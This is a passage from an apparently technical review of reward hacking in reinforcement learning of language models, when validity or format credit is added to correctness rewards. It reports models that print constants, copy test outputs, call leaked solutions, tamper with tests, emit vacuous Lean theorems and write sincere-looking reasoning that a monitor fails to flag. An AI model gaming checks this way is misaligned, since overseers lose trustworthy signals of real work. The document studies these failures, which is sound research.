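The assumption about effort is also questionable for programs. Holmstrom and Milgrom provide a more general formula for cases where the tasks are not perfect substitutes. If the employer can measure the first task exactly but not the second, and the worker does some of both, the best rate of pay for the first is

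B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are what slightly more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ measures how quickly the cost of further effort on the second task rises as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should pay less than the first task is worth. If effort on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more.

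Rewarding validity could help or hurt correctness. A model that learns the rules of Python also becomes better at writing correct programs. But if the model achieves validity by avoiding difficult constructions that a correct solution needs, the two goals compete. That competition would have to come from something like limited capacity, or the fact that making one program more likely makes others less likely, because a language model doesn't dislike effort as a worker might.

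*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a model based on limited resources instead of effort. A person values several attributes of the world that draw on the same resources, so beyond some point improving one means reducing another. A machine maximises a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its minimum. If one had not, the machine could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute.

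One example of the model is a recommendation system with four equally important attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community. No attribute can fall below 0, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the designer rewards only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the others fall to 0. The rewarded part rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total falls from 20 to 14.1.

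The loss can be much larger if the omitted attributes have no such floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person's utility can fall below any chosen level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if pushing any attribute to an extreme eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. The second condition is typical when each further improvement brings less benefit or takes more resources.

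When the reward covers only validity, correctness is an omitted attribute. The share of correct programs can't fall below zero, so the loss is limited, but a model that never writes a correct program is useless. If the reward also covers correctness, the theorem no longer implies that correctness will fall to its minimum, though the developer may still give validity too much weight relative to correctness.

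The theorem applies to any attribute the reward still leaves out, provided that attribute competes with the rewarded ones. In the Countdown experiment, neither reward included coverage, which could help explain why coverage fell below the supervised model's level in both RLOO runs. However, this gives no reason to expect a larger fall under the program reward.

### Can a reward that includes correctness be hacked?

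Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a definition that applies whether or not the proxy includes the real goal. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π', that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π') and J_true(π) > J_true(π')

J is the average total reward that a policy earns. Switching from π to π' would then improve the proxy but worsen the true result.

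In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, no set of rooms scores higher than a set the owner would prefer. If it gives a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. An incomplete proxy can therefore be safe, but small changes in what it leaves out can make it hackable.

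The same test applies when the proxy reward is 0.2 for a valid program and 1 for a correct one, and the true reward is correctness. For a single prompt and a model that always gives the same answer, this pair of rewards is unhackable, because correct programs rank first under both and the bonus only separates valid but incorrect programs from invalid ones.

The proxy and the true reward can rank models differently when the rewards are averaged over several prompts. Suppose one model solves one problem in ten and writes invalid programs for the rest, so it averages 0.1 under both rewards. A second model solves none but always writes valid programs. It averages 0.2 under the proxy and 0 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse model higher. Random sampling on a single prompt can have the same effect, and the break-even formula shows when a trivial program would score higher under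 the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is hard to avoid. If all stochastic policies are possible, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same score. For a fixed starting state, potential-based shaping meets the first condition, but lasting credit for validity meets neither. The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and it also holds for smaller sets of policies that include every small variation on some policy.

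If there are only finitely many policies to choose from, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, given a technical condition on how the policies differ. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that condition. A real language model can't represent every possible policy, so the first theorem may not apply to it exactly. But the example with ten problems requires only two policies, and a language model could plausibly learn both.

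Of the three theories, only this one directly covers a reward that includes the goal, but its conclusion is the weakest. A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if training would never encounter the policies they rank differently. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who deliberately built flawed proxies for several tasks and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

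*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking using two conditions. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a starting policy, the base policy, and optimising the proxy must produce a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy had. If single-attempt accuracy is the true reward, the Countdown model did not hack its reward in this sense, because accuracy rose during training. But this definition misses any displacement that shows up only in comparison with a run without the bonus.

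Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work could measure hackability by how likely training is to encounter policies that the proxy ranks wrongly. This likelihood would depend on the training method as well as the reward, since a model changes through many small updates and may never reach the policy with the highest reward.

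## Why can training settle on the easy reward even when its weight is small?

A small bonus for validity can affect training as much as a large one, because updates depend on advantages, and the way GRPO computes advantages can erase the difference in bonus size. The break-even analysis compares average rewards, so it misses this effect when it implies that a small enough bonus is harmless on any problem the model sometimes solves.

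### How GRPO enlarges small differences

Suppose a model writes a group of 16 Countdown programs and none is correct. Twelve follow the number rule but miss the target, so each earns 0.5. The other four run but break the number rule, so each earns 0.3. The mean reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so GRPO gives each of the twelve an advantage of 0.05/0.087 = 0.58 and each of the four an advantage of −0.15/0.087 = −1.73.

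If the designer cuts the credit for the number rule from 0.2 to 0.02, the twelve samples that follow the rule earn 0.32 and the four that don't still earn 0.30. The gap between them is ten times smaller, but so is the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group mean by that standard deviation, so its advantages stay the same. RLOO skips this division, so its advantages shrink tenfold.

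| Rewards in a group of 16 | GRPO advantages | RLOO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 12 earn 0.50, 4 earn 0.30 | +0.58 and −1.73 | +0.053 and −0.16 |
| 12 earn 0.32, 4 earn 0.30 | +0.58 and −1.73 | +0.0053 and −0.016 |
| 8 earn 1, 8 earn 0 | +1 and −1 | +0.53 and −0.53 |

The last row shows a group in which half the programs are correct and the reward is binary. One update combines many groups, so the relative sizes of their advantages matter. Under RLOO, the advantages of the better programs are about 100 times larger in the half-correct group than in the group with the 0.02 gap. Under GRPO, the two groups have a similar influence, although the half-correct group rewards solving the problem and the other rewards only obeying a rule. The arithmetic is the same if the twelve programs are valid and the four are not.

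In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) derive the general result that if every answer in a group earns the same main reward, the weight of any additional reward almost cancels out of the GRPO advantages. The weight matters only when the differences in reward between answers are so small that they approach the constant in the denominator, 0.000001 in their training program.

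The weight generally matters again when the main reward varies within the group. If one of the twelve programs had hit the target and earned 1, the gap in advantage between the legal and illegal wrong programs would be 1.26 with a credit of 0.2, but only 0.12 with a credit of 0.02.

How often the weight cancels therefore depends on how often the model fails every attempt in a group. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, about 72% of groups of 16 contain no correct program, compared with about 3% if it solves the problem 20% of the time. The weight thus cancels most often on hard problems, where developers are most likely to add partial credit.

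*CONCUR* (2026), a study of training with several rewards, notes that the additional rewards can also determine the ranking alone when every answer in a group is correct. This can't happen with validity, because every correct program is valid and earns the same credit for it.

The Countdown students used RLOO, so this mechanism cannot explain their result.

### Does the division cause harm in practice?

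Wang (2026) tested the mechanism in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* by training language models to act in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. Completing a task earned a reward of 10. The model also predicted what it would observe next and earned a bonus whenever its predictions became more accurate. This bonus could total at most 0.1 per attempt.

Even so, the model learned to make its surroundings predictable instead of doing the tasks. Its prediction accuracy approached 100% while its success rate fell to almost zero. Wang repeated the training with the bonus cut to a third and a tenth of its original size, and all three runs ended with success rates of 0% or 1%. Removing only the division by the standard deviation returned the success rate to what it was in training without the bonus.

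Wang's result is strong evidence that dividing by the standard deviation can make a tiny reward destructive, but the setting exaggerates the effect. Wang's program pooled up to 200 steps from four attempts for comparison, which produced advantages of around 7 to 9. In a group of 16 programs, no GRPO advantage can exceed 3.87.

The same experiments are somewhat reassuring about validity rewards. All of Wang's runs included a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, and the runs with this penalty but no prediction bonus did not collapse. In Wang's account, a small reward is dangerous when it keeps varying within groups while other rewards barely vary. Once a model almost always acts validly, the penalty hardly varies and has little effect. A reward for valid programs may lose its effect in the same way, but a model could still stop attempting difficult solutions before then.

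Other comparisons suggest that the effect of removing the division depends on the type of reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that, with the division, scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 can produce advantages similar to those from 0, 0.5 and 1. Replacing the division with a fixed scaling factor led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also found that removing the division helped when scores were finely graded and noisy. Removing it made little difference when rewards were rare and free of noise, as a reliable binary reward for correctness would be.

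### When a model is too weak for its task

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, proposed a similar explanation for cheating in code generation. They trained models to write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. An incorrect kernel earned nothing, while a correct one earned 0.3 plus a score for its speed compared with an existing implementation.

In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the existing implementation instead of writing a kernel. Baronio and colleagues argue that this cheating usually happens when a task is too hard for the model. If its real attempts all fail, the fake kernels are probably the only ones that earn a reward, and normalisation then reinforces them disproportionately.

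If one kernel in a group of 16 earns a reward and the others earn nothing, its GRPO advantage is 3.87, however small the reward. If eight earn the same reward, each has an advantage of 1. Under RLOO, the single kernel's advantage would be only 1.9 times that of each of the eight. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to rare successes, which helps training if they are real but harms it if they are fake.

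Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, but it also exploited loopholes, so they added stricter checks. They did not train the weaker model without normalisation, so their explanation of normalisation's role remains untested.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) gives evidence for the other part of the explanation, that cheating spreads when honest rewards are scarce. Wu and Tang trained two small models that could tamper with their own tests. With easier problems, one model no longer returned to cheating after an honest phase, but the other still did. When they limited how many correct solutions could influence each update, both models returned to cheating sooner.

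When no program in a group is correct, a valid but wrong program earns the highest reward in the group, so training reinforces it just as it would a fake kernel.

### A model of two competing rewards

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied when training favours an easy reward over a hard one. In their mathematical model, each answer can earn a primary reward, such as one for correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as one for brevity. Both rewards are binary. For a given prompt, the policy chooses among three actions, with these chances of earning each combination:

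| Action | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Favour the auxiliary | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Favour the primary | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The number η measures how compatible the rewards are. If η is 0, no answer can earn both. The number ρ is the chance that an answer aimed at the primary reward earns that reward, given that the answer does not earn both. The auxiliary-favouring action always earns the auxiliary reward, which reflects the assumption that this reward is easier to get.

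Li and colleagues call a rule for combining the rewards symmetric if swapping the two rewards leaves the total unchanged, as with a simple average. Their Theorem 1 covers symmetric rules under which one reward is worth more than none and two are worth at least as much as one. For these rules, if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average updates eventually drive the probability of the auxiliary-favouring action to 1, whatever the starting probabilities.

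The two actions are equally likely to earn both rewards. When they don't, the auxiliary-favouring action still earns one reward every time, while the primary-favouring action earns one only with probability ρ. The difference between their average rewards is therefore

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (value of one reward − value of none)

If η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and the rule is a simple average, the auxiliary-favouring action earns 0.55 and the primary-favouring action earns 0.505. This small difference is enough for training to settle on the auxiliary-favouring action. The primary-favouring action may become more likely at first, because both actions beat doing neither and a common action receives larger updates. But once the policy has almost stopped doing neither, the average advantage across the two remaining actions must be close to zero. The primary-favouring action has the lower average reward, so its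 advantage is then negative and it becomes steadily less likely.

Li and colleagues computed an example in which the policy started with a 45% chance of taking the action that favours the primary reward and a 5% chance of taking the one that favours the auxiliary reward. The auxiliary-favouring action still reached 99% after about 10,000 updates. If the difference in reward is very small, this can take a million updates, so the theorem describes the eventual result of training rather than the result of a run of ordinary length.

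Whether the takeover counts as a failure depends on what the developer wants. If only the primary reward matters, the policy that favours the auxiliary reward is worse whenever ρ is above 0. If the developer also values brevity and correct answers are very rare, they might prefer the short answers.

The proof does not depend on dividing by the standard deviation, so it also covers Dr. GRPO, a variant that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes as subtracting a baseline without that division. It applies to RLOO too, because RLOO's advantages differ from Dr. GRPO's only by a constant factor.

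The division matters when the auxiliary reward has a smaller weight. Li and colleagues calculated the largest auxiliary weight at which training still selects the action that favours the primary reward. They used groups of eight, incompatible rewards and a primary weight of 1.

| Success rate ρ | Without the division | GRPO, starting mostly with the primary action | GRPO, starting mostly with the auxiliary action |
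|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

Without the division, the action with the higher average reward wins, as in the break-even analysis. The division makes the auxiliary reward less likely to displace the primary reward when success is common, but more likely to when success is rare. The 0 in the last row means the auxiliary-favouring action won even with a weight of 0.001. When no answer in a group earns the primary reward, the auxiliary reward's weight doesn't change the advantage GRPO gives to answers that earn it.

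### Short guesses, negative answers and programs that exit at once

Li and colleagues then trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, for 500 steps in groups of eight. The primary reward was always for correctness. In mathematics, the auxiliary reward went either to answers shorter than 200 tokens or, to imitate a faulty grader, to negative final answers. Only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. In programming, the auxiliary reward went to programs that ran either in under 60 milliseconds or in under 3 milliseconds, and no correct program met the 3-millisecond limit.

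The table gives pass@4 on problems outside the training set. "Sum" weights the two rewards equally, and "gate" is the remedy Li and colleagues propose.

| Model and auxiliary reward | Before training | Correctness only | Sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, short answer | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.453 |
| 4B, short answer | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.581 |
| 1.7B, negative answer | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.494 |
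| 4B, negative answer | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.632 |
| 1.7B, under 60 ms | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.355 |
| 4B, under 60 ms | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.595 |
| 1.7B, under 3 ms | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.335 |
| 4B, under 3 ms | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.585 |

Every summed reward clearly displaced correctness, with much lower success than rewarding correctness alone. With the brevity reward, the 4B model's answers shrank to an average of nine tokens, enough for a guess but not for any reasoning steps. Its pass@4 was still above the untrained model's, but that baseline is misleadingly low. The untrained model's answers averaged 497 tokens and the limit was 512, so many were probably cut off.

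The experiment that rewarded programs for exiting within 3 milliseconds is the closest to the validity problem. After training on the summed reward, 98.4% of the 1.7B model's programs finished within the limit, and none of its samples solved a test problem. One example that Li and colleagues print is the trivial program from the break-even analysis, which outputs a constant without reading its input. The easy reward was also common before training, when 64.1% of the model's programs exited in time.

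The problem also affected larger models and models that were more accurate at the start. With the negative-answer reward, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model performed about as well as it did with correctness-only training for most of the run. Its single-attempt accuracy then fell to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% with correctness-only training. A short trial could easily have missed this drop. On a different set of problems, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 49.9% to 6.5%.

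Li and colleagues tried the summed reward with Dr. GRPO, and success again ended far below the correctness-only level in all eight settings in the table. This agrees with the theorem, since equal weights favour the easy reward even without the division. A KL penalty did not help in mathematics either. With a coefficient of 0.01 the models still collapsed, and at 1 they hardly learned anything.

These differences are far larger than the noise of about 0.02 that Li and colleagues report. One of the other combination rules they tested is equivalent to the sum for these rewards, so it served as a repeat run. On the 1.7B model with the brevity reward, single-attempt accuracy was 12.5% in that run and 11.9% in the original.

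### Does a smaller weight prevent the collapse?

In one setting, training did not settle on the easy reward. With a weight of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for a negative answer, the 4B model reached a pass@4 of 0.616 and gave negative answers 4.1% of the time. Training on correctness alone gave similar results, with a pass@4 of 0.634 and negative answers 3.9% of the time.

The same weights failed in the other three mathematics settings. The 4B model reached only 0.213 with the brevity reward, while the 1.7B model reached 0.202 with the brevity reward and 0.040 with the reward for negative answers. Li and colleagues also tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for negative answers on the 1.7B model. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 2–3%, compared with 31% with the correctness reward alone.

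Li and colleagues attribute this to groups with no correct answer, in which GRPO cancels the weight when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That could also explain why the stronger model did not settle on the easy reward in one setting, since it would have fewer such groups. But they tested Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, only with equal weights, so their experiments do not show whether a weight of 0.1 would have been safe without it. Wang's experiment isolates the effect of the division more directly, though with a different kind of bonus.

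### Paying the easy reward only with the hard one

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). It chooses one reward as the anchor and gives credit for the others only when an answer has earned it. With correctness C as the anchor and one auxiliary reward A, the formula is

R = C × (1 + λA)/(1 + λ)

The number λ sets the weight of the auxiliary reward. In the main experiments it was 1, so a wrong answer earned 0 whether or not it was short, a long correct answer earned 0.5, and a short correct answer earned 1. If there are several auxiliary rewards, each has its own λ, and the formula adds their contributions inside the brackets.

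Theorem 2 shows that gating reverses the outcome for the same three actions. GRPO's average updates drive the probability of the primary-favouring action to 1 for every positive λ, provided that the anchor is the primary reward, η < 1 and ρ > 0. With gating, an answer that earns only the auxiliary reward scores 0, the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. An answer that earns the primary reward always scores more than 0, even if such answers are rare.

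In the experiments, gating kept success close to the correctness-only level in most settings and still gave some of the auxiliary benefit. The 4B model's mathematical answers became 44% shorter, while pass@4 fell by about five percentage points. With the 60-millisecond reward, its programs ran about 11% faster on average with no loss of success. The value of λ mattered little. On the 1.7B model with the brevity reward, accuracy was between 25% and 28% for values from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31% for correctness alone.

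Even with the gate, the model also gave short answers to problems it could not solve. With λ = 1, 38.6% of the 1.7B model's answers to the test problems were short and wrong, although such answers never earned any reward in training. In the correctness-only run, only 11.4% of answers were short, right or wrong. The model had apparently learned from its correct answers to be brief, and it was also brief on problems that needed more work.

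A correct answer should also earn some reward without the auxiliary one. Li and colleagues tried a stricter rule that gave no reward unless an answer was correct and also met the auxiliary criterion. With brevity as that criterion, the 4B model reached a pass@4 of 0.219, no better than when the two rewards were added. A long correct solution earned nothing under the stricter rule, so the model had no incentive to work through a problem it could not solve briefly.

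*What Broke & Why* describes a similar fix for an agent that searches for information. When the rewards were simply added together, the agent could earn those for things like low cost even when its answer was wrong. Multiplying those rewards by the answer's score solved the problem.

### Choosing the primary reward

TAG also includes a method for choosing the anchor when the developer has not decided which reward should come first. It trains a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measures how far each copy has moved from the starting model, and uses the reward that caused the smallest change as the anchor. The reasoning is that a reward with an easy shortcut will pull the model towards behaviour it almost never showed before.

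The measure is the KL divergence per token, calculated on text that the trained copy writes. The starting model's text would rarely contain the new behaviour, so it would show little about how unusual that behaviour is. On the two Qwen3 models, the copies trained on auxiliary rewards moved 2.8 to 23 times as far from the starting model as those trained on correctness, so the method selected correctness every time. Measuring on the starting model's text would have led to the wrong choice for the 4B model with the brevity reward.

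This method could choose the wrong anchor if the auxiliary reward were for validity. A model that writes valid programs 95% of the time might hardly change when trained on validity alone, so the method would choose validity as the anchor. With λ = 1, the formula would then give 0.5 to a valid but wrong program and 1 to a correct one, which is ordinary partial credit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee that a reward matches the real goal. A developer who already knows that correctness is the goal can make it the anchor directly, but the gated reward is then the same as a reward for correctness alone, because every correct program is valid.

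### How far the results apply to validity

Because every correct program is valid, there is also a limit to how far Theorem 1 applies to a validity bonus. In the theorem, an answer can earn the primary reward and miss the auxiliary one, as a long correct solution does with a brevity reward, whereas a correct program always earns both. With equal weights, a program earns 0.5 for running, and the break-even accuracy is 20% if 80% of serious attempts run. A model above that accuracy earns more from serious attempts than from trivial programs, so the easy reward has no initial advantage.

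The theorem also assumes a fixed success rate ρ, so the policy can choose the primary-favouring action more or less often but can't get better at it. The theorem therefore leaves out the possibility that practice at writing valid programs will raise accuracy, which is the benefit developers hope for from a validity bonus. The experiments could not show that benefit either, because a model learns almost nothing about mathematics from a reward for negative answers, and nothing about solving these programming problems from a reward for exiting within 3 milliseconds.

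## What happens in practice when code and proofs are rewarded for compiling?

Developers have long graded wrong programs by how far they get before failing. *CodeRL* (Le et al., 2022), an early system for training a language model to program with reinforcement learning, gave the largest penalty to code that did not compile, a smaller one to code that crashed, and the smallest to code that ran but failed a test. Only code that passed every test earned a positive reward. Sijwali and Saha's staged reward ranks failures in the same order.

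Few studies compare such a ranking with an otherwise identical run that gives wrong programs nothing, so most of the evidence is less direct.

### A fifth of the full reward for running

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison directly in *Agnostics*. They trained small models to write in languages that are scarce in training data, such as Lua and Fortran. Their verifier judges a program only by what it prints for a given input, so it works for any language. Their usual reward is binary, but in a side experiment they trained Qwen3 4B to solve competitive-programming problems in Lua and gave 0.2 to any program that finished without an error and printed a wrong answer. A program that passed every test still earned 1.

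The table gives pass@1, in percent, on held-out problems from Codeforces, the contest site that also supplied the training problems, and on LiveCodeBench, a separate collection.

| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 24.76 | 23.00 |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 13.33 | 18.57 |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 15.62 | 20.16 |

The paper's text gives the Fortran model as the comparison, but its results table lists the Lua model. The Lua model is the right comparison because the partial-credit runs also used Lua.

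During training, the reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from correct programs. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues inspected the outputs and often found a program labelled as a "draft" that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". This is the trivial program from the break-even analysis. They also tried rewarding programs that passed only the tests shown in the prompt, and the models learned to copy those tests' expected outputs into the code.

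The loss on the Codeforces problems is probably real. That test set has 105 problems, so a score of about 25% has a standard error of roughly 4 points, and both partial-credit runs fell short by more than twice that. The evidence from LiveCodeBench is weaker. The same team trained 15 other Lua models with correctness-only rewards to compare group sizes and temperatures, though some of these models may have used an earlier version of the training problems. They scored between 19.40 and 21.98, so the 23.00 in the table is the best of 16 runs. The average of all 16 is 20.8, only 1.4 points above the average of the two partial-credit runs. If the comparison model was a lucky run, the Codeforces gap is somewhat inflated too, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of nine points or more.

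The model still improved when it received partial credit for code that ran. It scored 11 on LiveCodeBench before training and well above that after both partial-credit runs. The credit was harmful only in comparison with training without it.

The size of the credit may have offered little protection. Training used GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, so a credit of 0.02 would have had almost the same effect as 0.2 in any group without a correct program. Training also had no KL penalty. But Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues did not vary the credit or remove the division, so their runs do not show how much each of these choices contributed.

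### Building and verifying in Dafny

Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, allows a stronger check than unit tests. The programmer writes a specification, using `requires` clauses for the conditions the input must meet and `ensures` clauses for the conditions the result must meet. Dafny's verifier then tries to prove that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. A program can therefore compile and still fail verification.

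In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 Dafny tasks. A program received a reward of 1.0 if it verified, 0.1 if it only built, and 0 if it failed to build, changed the specification or switched off the verifier. On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

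That average combines rewards of 1 for programs that verified and 0.1 for programs that only built. Let V be the share of programs that verified. If all the others built, the average reward was V + 0.1(1 − V), which equals 0.581 when V is 0.534. If none of the others built, V was 0.581. So between 53% and 58% of the programs verified, and those that only built contributed at most 0.047 to the average.

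The model learned to write programs that verify, but a program can verify without doing what the task required. Tan examined the outputs that the training system had logged at every checkpoint for five held-out prompts and found three kinds of failure.

- **Weak specifications.** One task asked for the solution to a packing problem, but its only `ensures` clause required the result to be at least zero. The model wrote `result := 0;`, which verifies.
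- **Leaked solutions.** Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification contained a helper function that computed the area, and the model simply called that function.
- **Buildable templates.** The outputs became short and changed little from one checkpoint to the next, even where they did not verify. Tan attributes this partly to the 0.1 for building.

Only the templates can result from rewarding validity. A binary reward for verification would have given full reward to the constant zero and the call to the helper function. The leaked solution returns the right area, but the task gave the model no practice in working out the answer. Five prompts out of 265 are enough to show that these failures occur, but not how often.

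Tan next tried to remove the faulty tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks on difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the written request, and how much of the solution the specification revealed. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 tasks. In a new run on these tasks, the average held-out reward started at 0.003, reached 0.247 after 120 steps and fell to 0.097 by step 150. The reward on the training tasks also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so the model had not just memorised its training problems.

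A model whose programs always built but never verified would score 0.1, very close to the final score. But that final score would also result if 9.7% of programs verified and no others built. Tan does not give the breakdown, so the 9.7% that the thesis later calls a pass rate is an upper limit on that rate.

By the same arithmetic, verification did decline, from at least 16% of the programs at the peak to at most 9.7% by the end. The run rewarded programs for building, but there was no run without that reward to compare it with, and training can deteriorate for other reasons. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, for example, report that some early runs damaged their model under one schedule for the size of the updates, and that the problem did not recur under another.

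In a later experiment, Tan recorded separately whether programs built and whether they verified. Tan switched to a model with 30 billion parameters and let it make up to four attempts at each task, showing it the verifier's error messages after each failure. The reward still included 0.1 for a program that built but didn't verify. On held-out tasks, the share of attempts that built rose from about 5% to 67%, while the share that verified rose from 1–2% to about 10%. The share of tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

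In this run, validity improved much faster than correctness, but correctness improved too. A model that can't yet write valid Dafny has to learn that first, so a faster rise in validity doesn't by itself show that validity displaced correctness. The repair attempts are more worrying. In the logged training episodes, the first attempt failed 558 times, and in 293 of those cases the model later submitted an empty or almost empty edit. It recovered and verified only 14 times. In one example that Tan prints, a program with an empty body built successfully but failed verification, the outcome that receives 0.1 credit. Tan does not test whether the credit caused these edits.

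### Lean statements that compile and say nothing

The gap between validity and meaning is especially wide in autoformalization, the translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language, such as Lean, that a computer can check. Lean's compiler can confirm that a formal statement is well formed, but not that it means the same thing as the original, and there are no test cases to run. According to *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026), language models often produce code that compiles but misses the intended meaning.

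In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate mathematical statements, but not their proofs, into Lean. Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so a statement can compile even if no one can prove it. A translation earned a reward of 1 if it compiled and another language model judged that it matched the original, and 0 otherwise. They then removed each check in turn and tested the resulting models on ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics problems.

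| Checks used in the reward | Compiled | Judged faithful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler and meaning | 35.58% | 57.14% | 26.15% |
| Compiler only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Meaning only | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0% |

(The paper names a slightly different starting model for the ablation than for its main results, from which the 26.15% comes, although the compilation rate is identical in both.)

When rewarded only for passing the compiler check, the model learned to give the same simple statement for every problem. Asked to formalise a theorem about complex functions, it wrote a theorem that asserts `False`, with `sorry` as the proof. When rewarded only for passing the meaning check, it copied the original wording into its answer, which preserved the meaning but was not Lean. Each check was easy to exploit alone, and combining them worked only because no single shortcut satisfied both.

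Huang and colleagues gave their model no reward for translations that only compiled, but it still learned to write translations that compile. The share that passed the checks for both compiling and meaning rose from 4.04% to 26.15%. *Mathesis* (2025) describes another Lean translator trained with feedback on both syntax and meaning.

The language model that judges meaning is also a proxy. In a manual review of translations that had compiled, people accepted 38.8% of those from the trained model, while the judge accepted 50.4%. For a rival system that had not been trained against such a judge, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 points too high in both cases, which suggests the trained model had not learned to exploit the judge's errors. The true success rate is still probably lower than the one in the table.

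A weaker meaning check shifted the results towards compiling. When Huang and colleagues used a smaller model as the judge during training, the trained model produced a translation that compiled within sixteen attempts for 79.8% of the problems in another test set, compared with 66.7% with the stronger judge. But the share of problems with a translation that also passed the meaning check was slightly lower, at 31.3% against 33.6%. On a single attempt, the model trained with the weaker judge did better on both measures, so the weaker judge did little harm. Huang and colleagues also used the smaller model to score the results, which may have favoured the model it had helped to train.

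Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ran a similar compile-only experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, also on ProofNet. They trained it for 1,000 steps with three seeds. Even `theorem foo : True := trivial`, which proves only that true is true, earned the full reward. The model again learned to exploit the compiler, so the result does not depend on a single run.

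Anwar and colleagues also looked at the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. It often read like a sincere attempt at the problem, with correct intermediate steps, but the final answer still exploited the compiler. A second language model used to detect such exploits from the reasoning became much less accurate as training went on, although nothing in the reward encouraged concealment. A developer who read only the reasoning could easily have concluded that training was going well.

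These Lean experiments show what happens when meaning is not rewarded. They correspond to Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of a job whose essential part is unpaid, and the outcome is as bad as that theory predicts. They do not show the effect of combining a small reward for compiling with a larger one for meaning.

### When a reward for form raised accuracy

Rewarding form alone does not always lead to this result. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for any answer in the right format, whether or not it was correct. A program checked that the answer followed the usual conventions and that its mathematical notation parsed. This is close to a validity reward, although the answers were ordinary mathematical solutions, not code.

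For about the first 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as quickly with the format reward as with a reward for correct answers. Xin and colleagues estimate that these early steps accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. The format-only run then stalled and had barely improved further after 100 steps.

They repeated the comparison with other models. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on three sets of competition problems. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the gain from the format reward as a share of the gain from the correctness reward.

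| Starting model | Before training | Format only | Correctness | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
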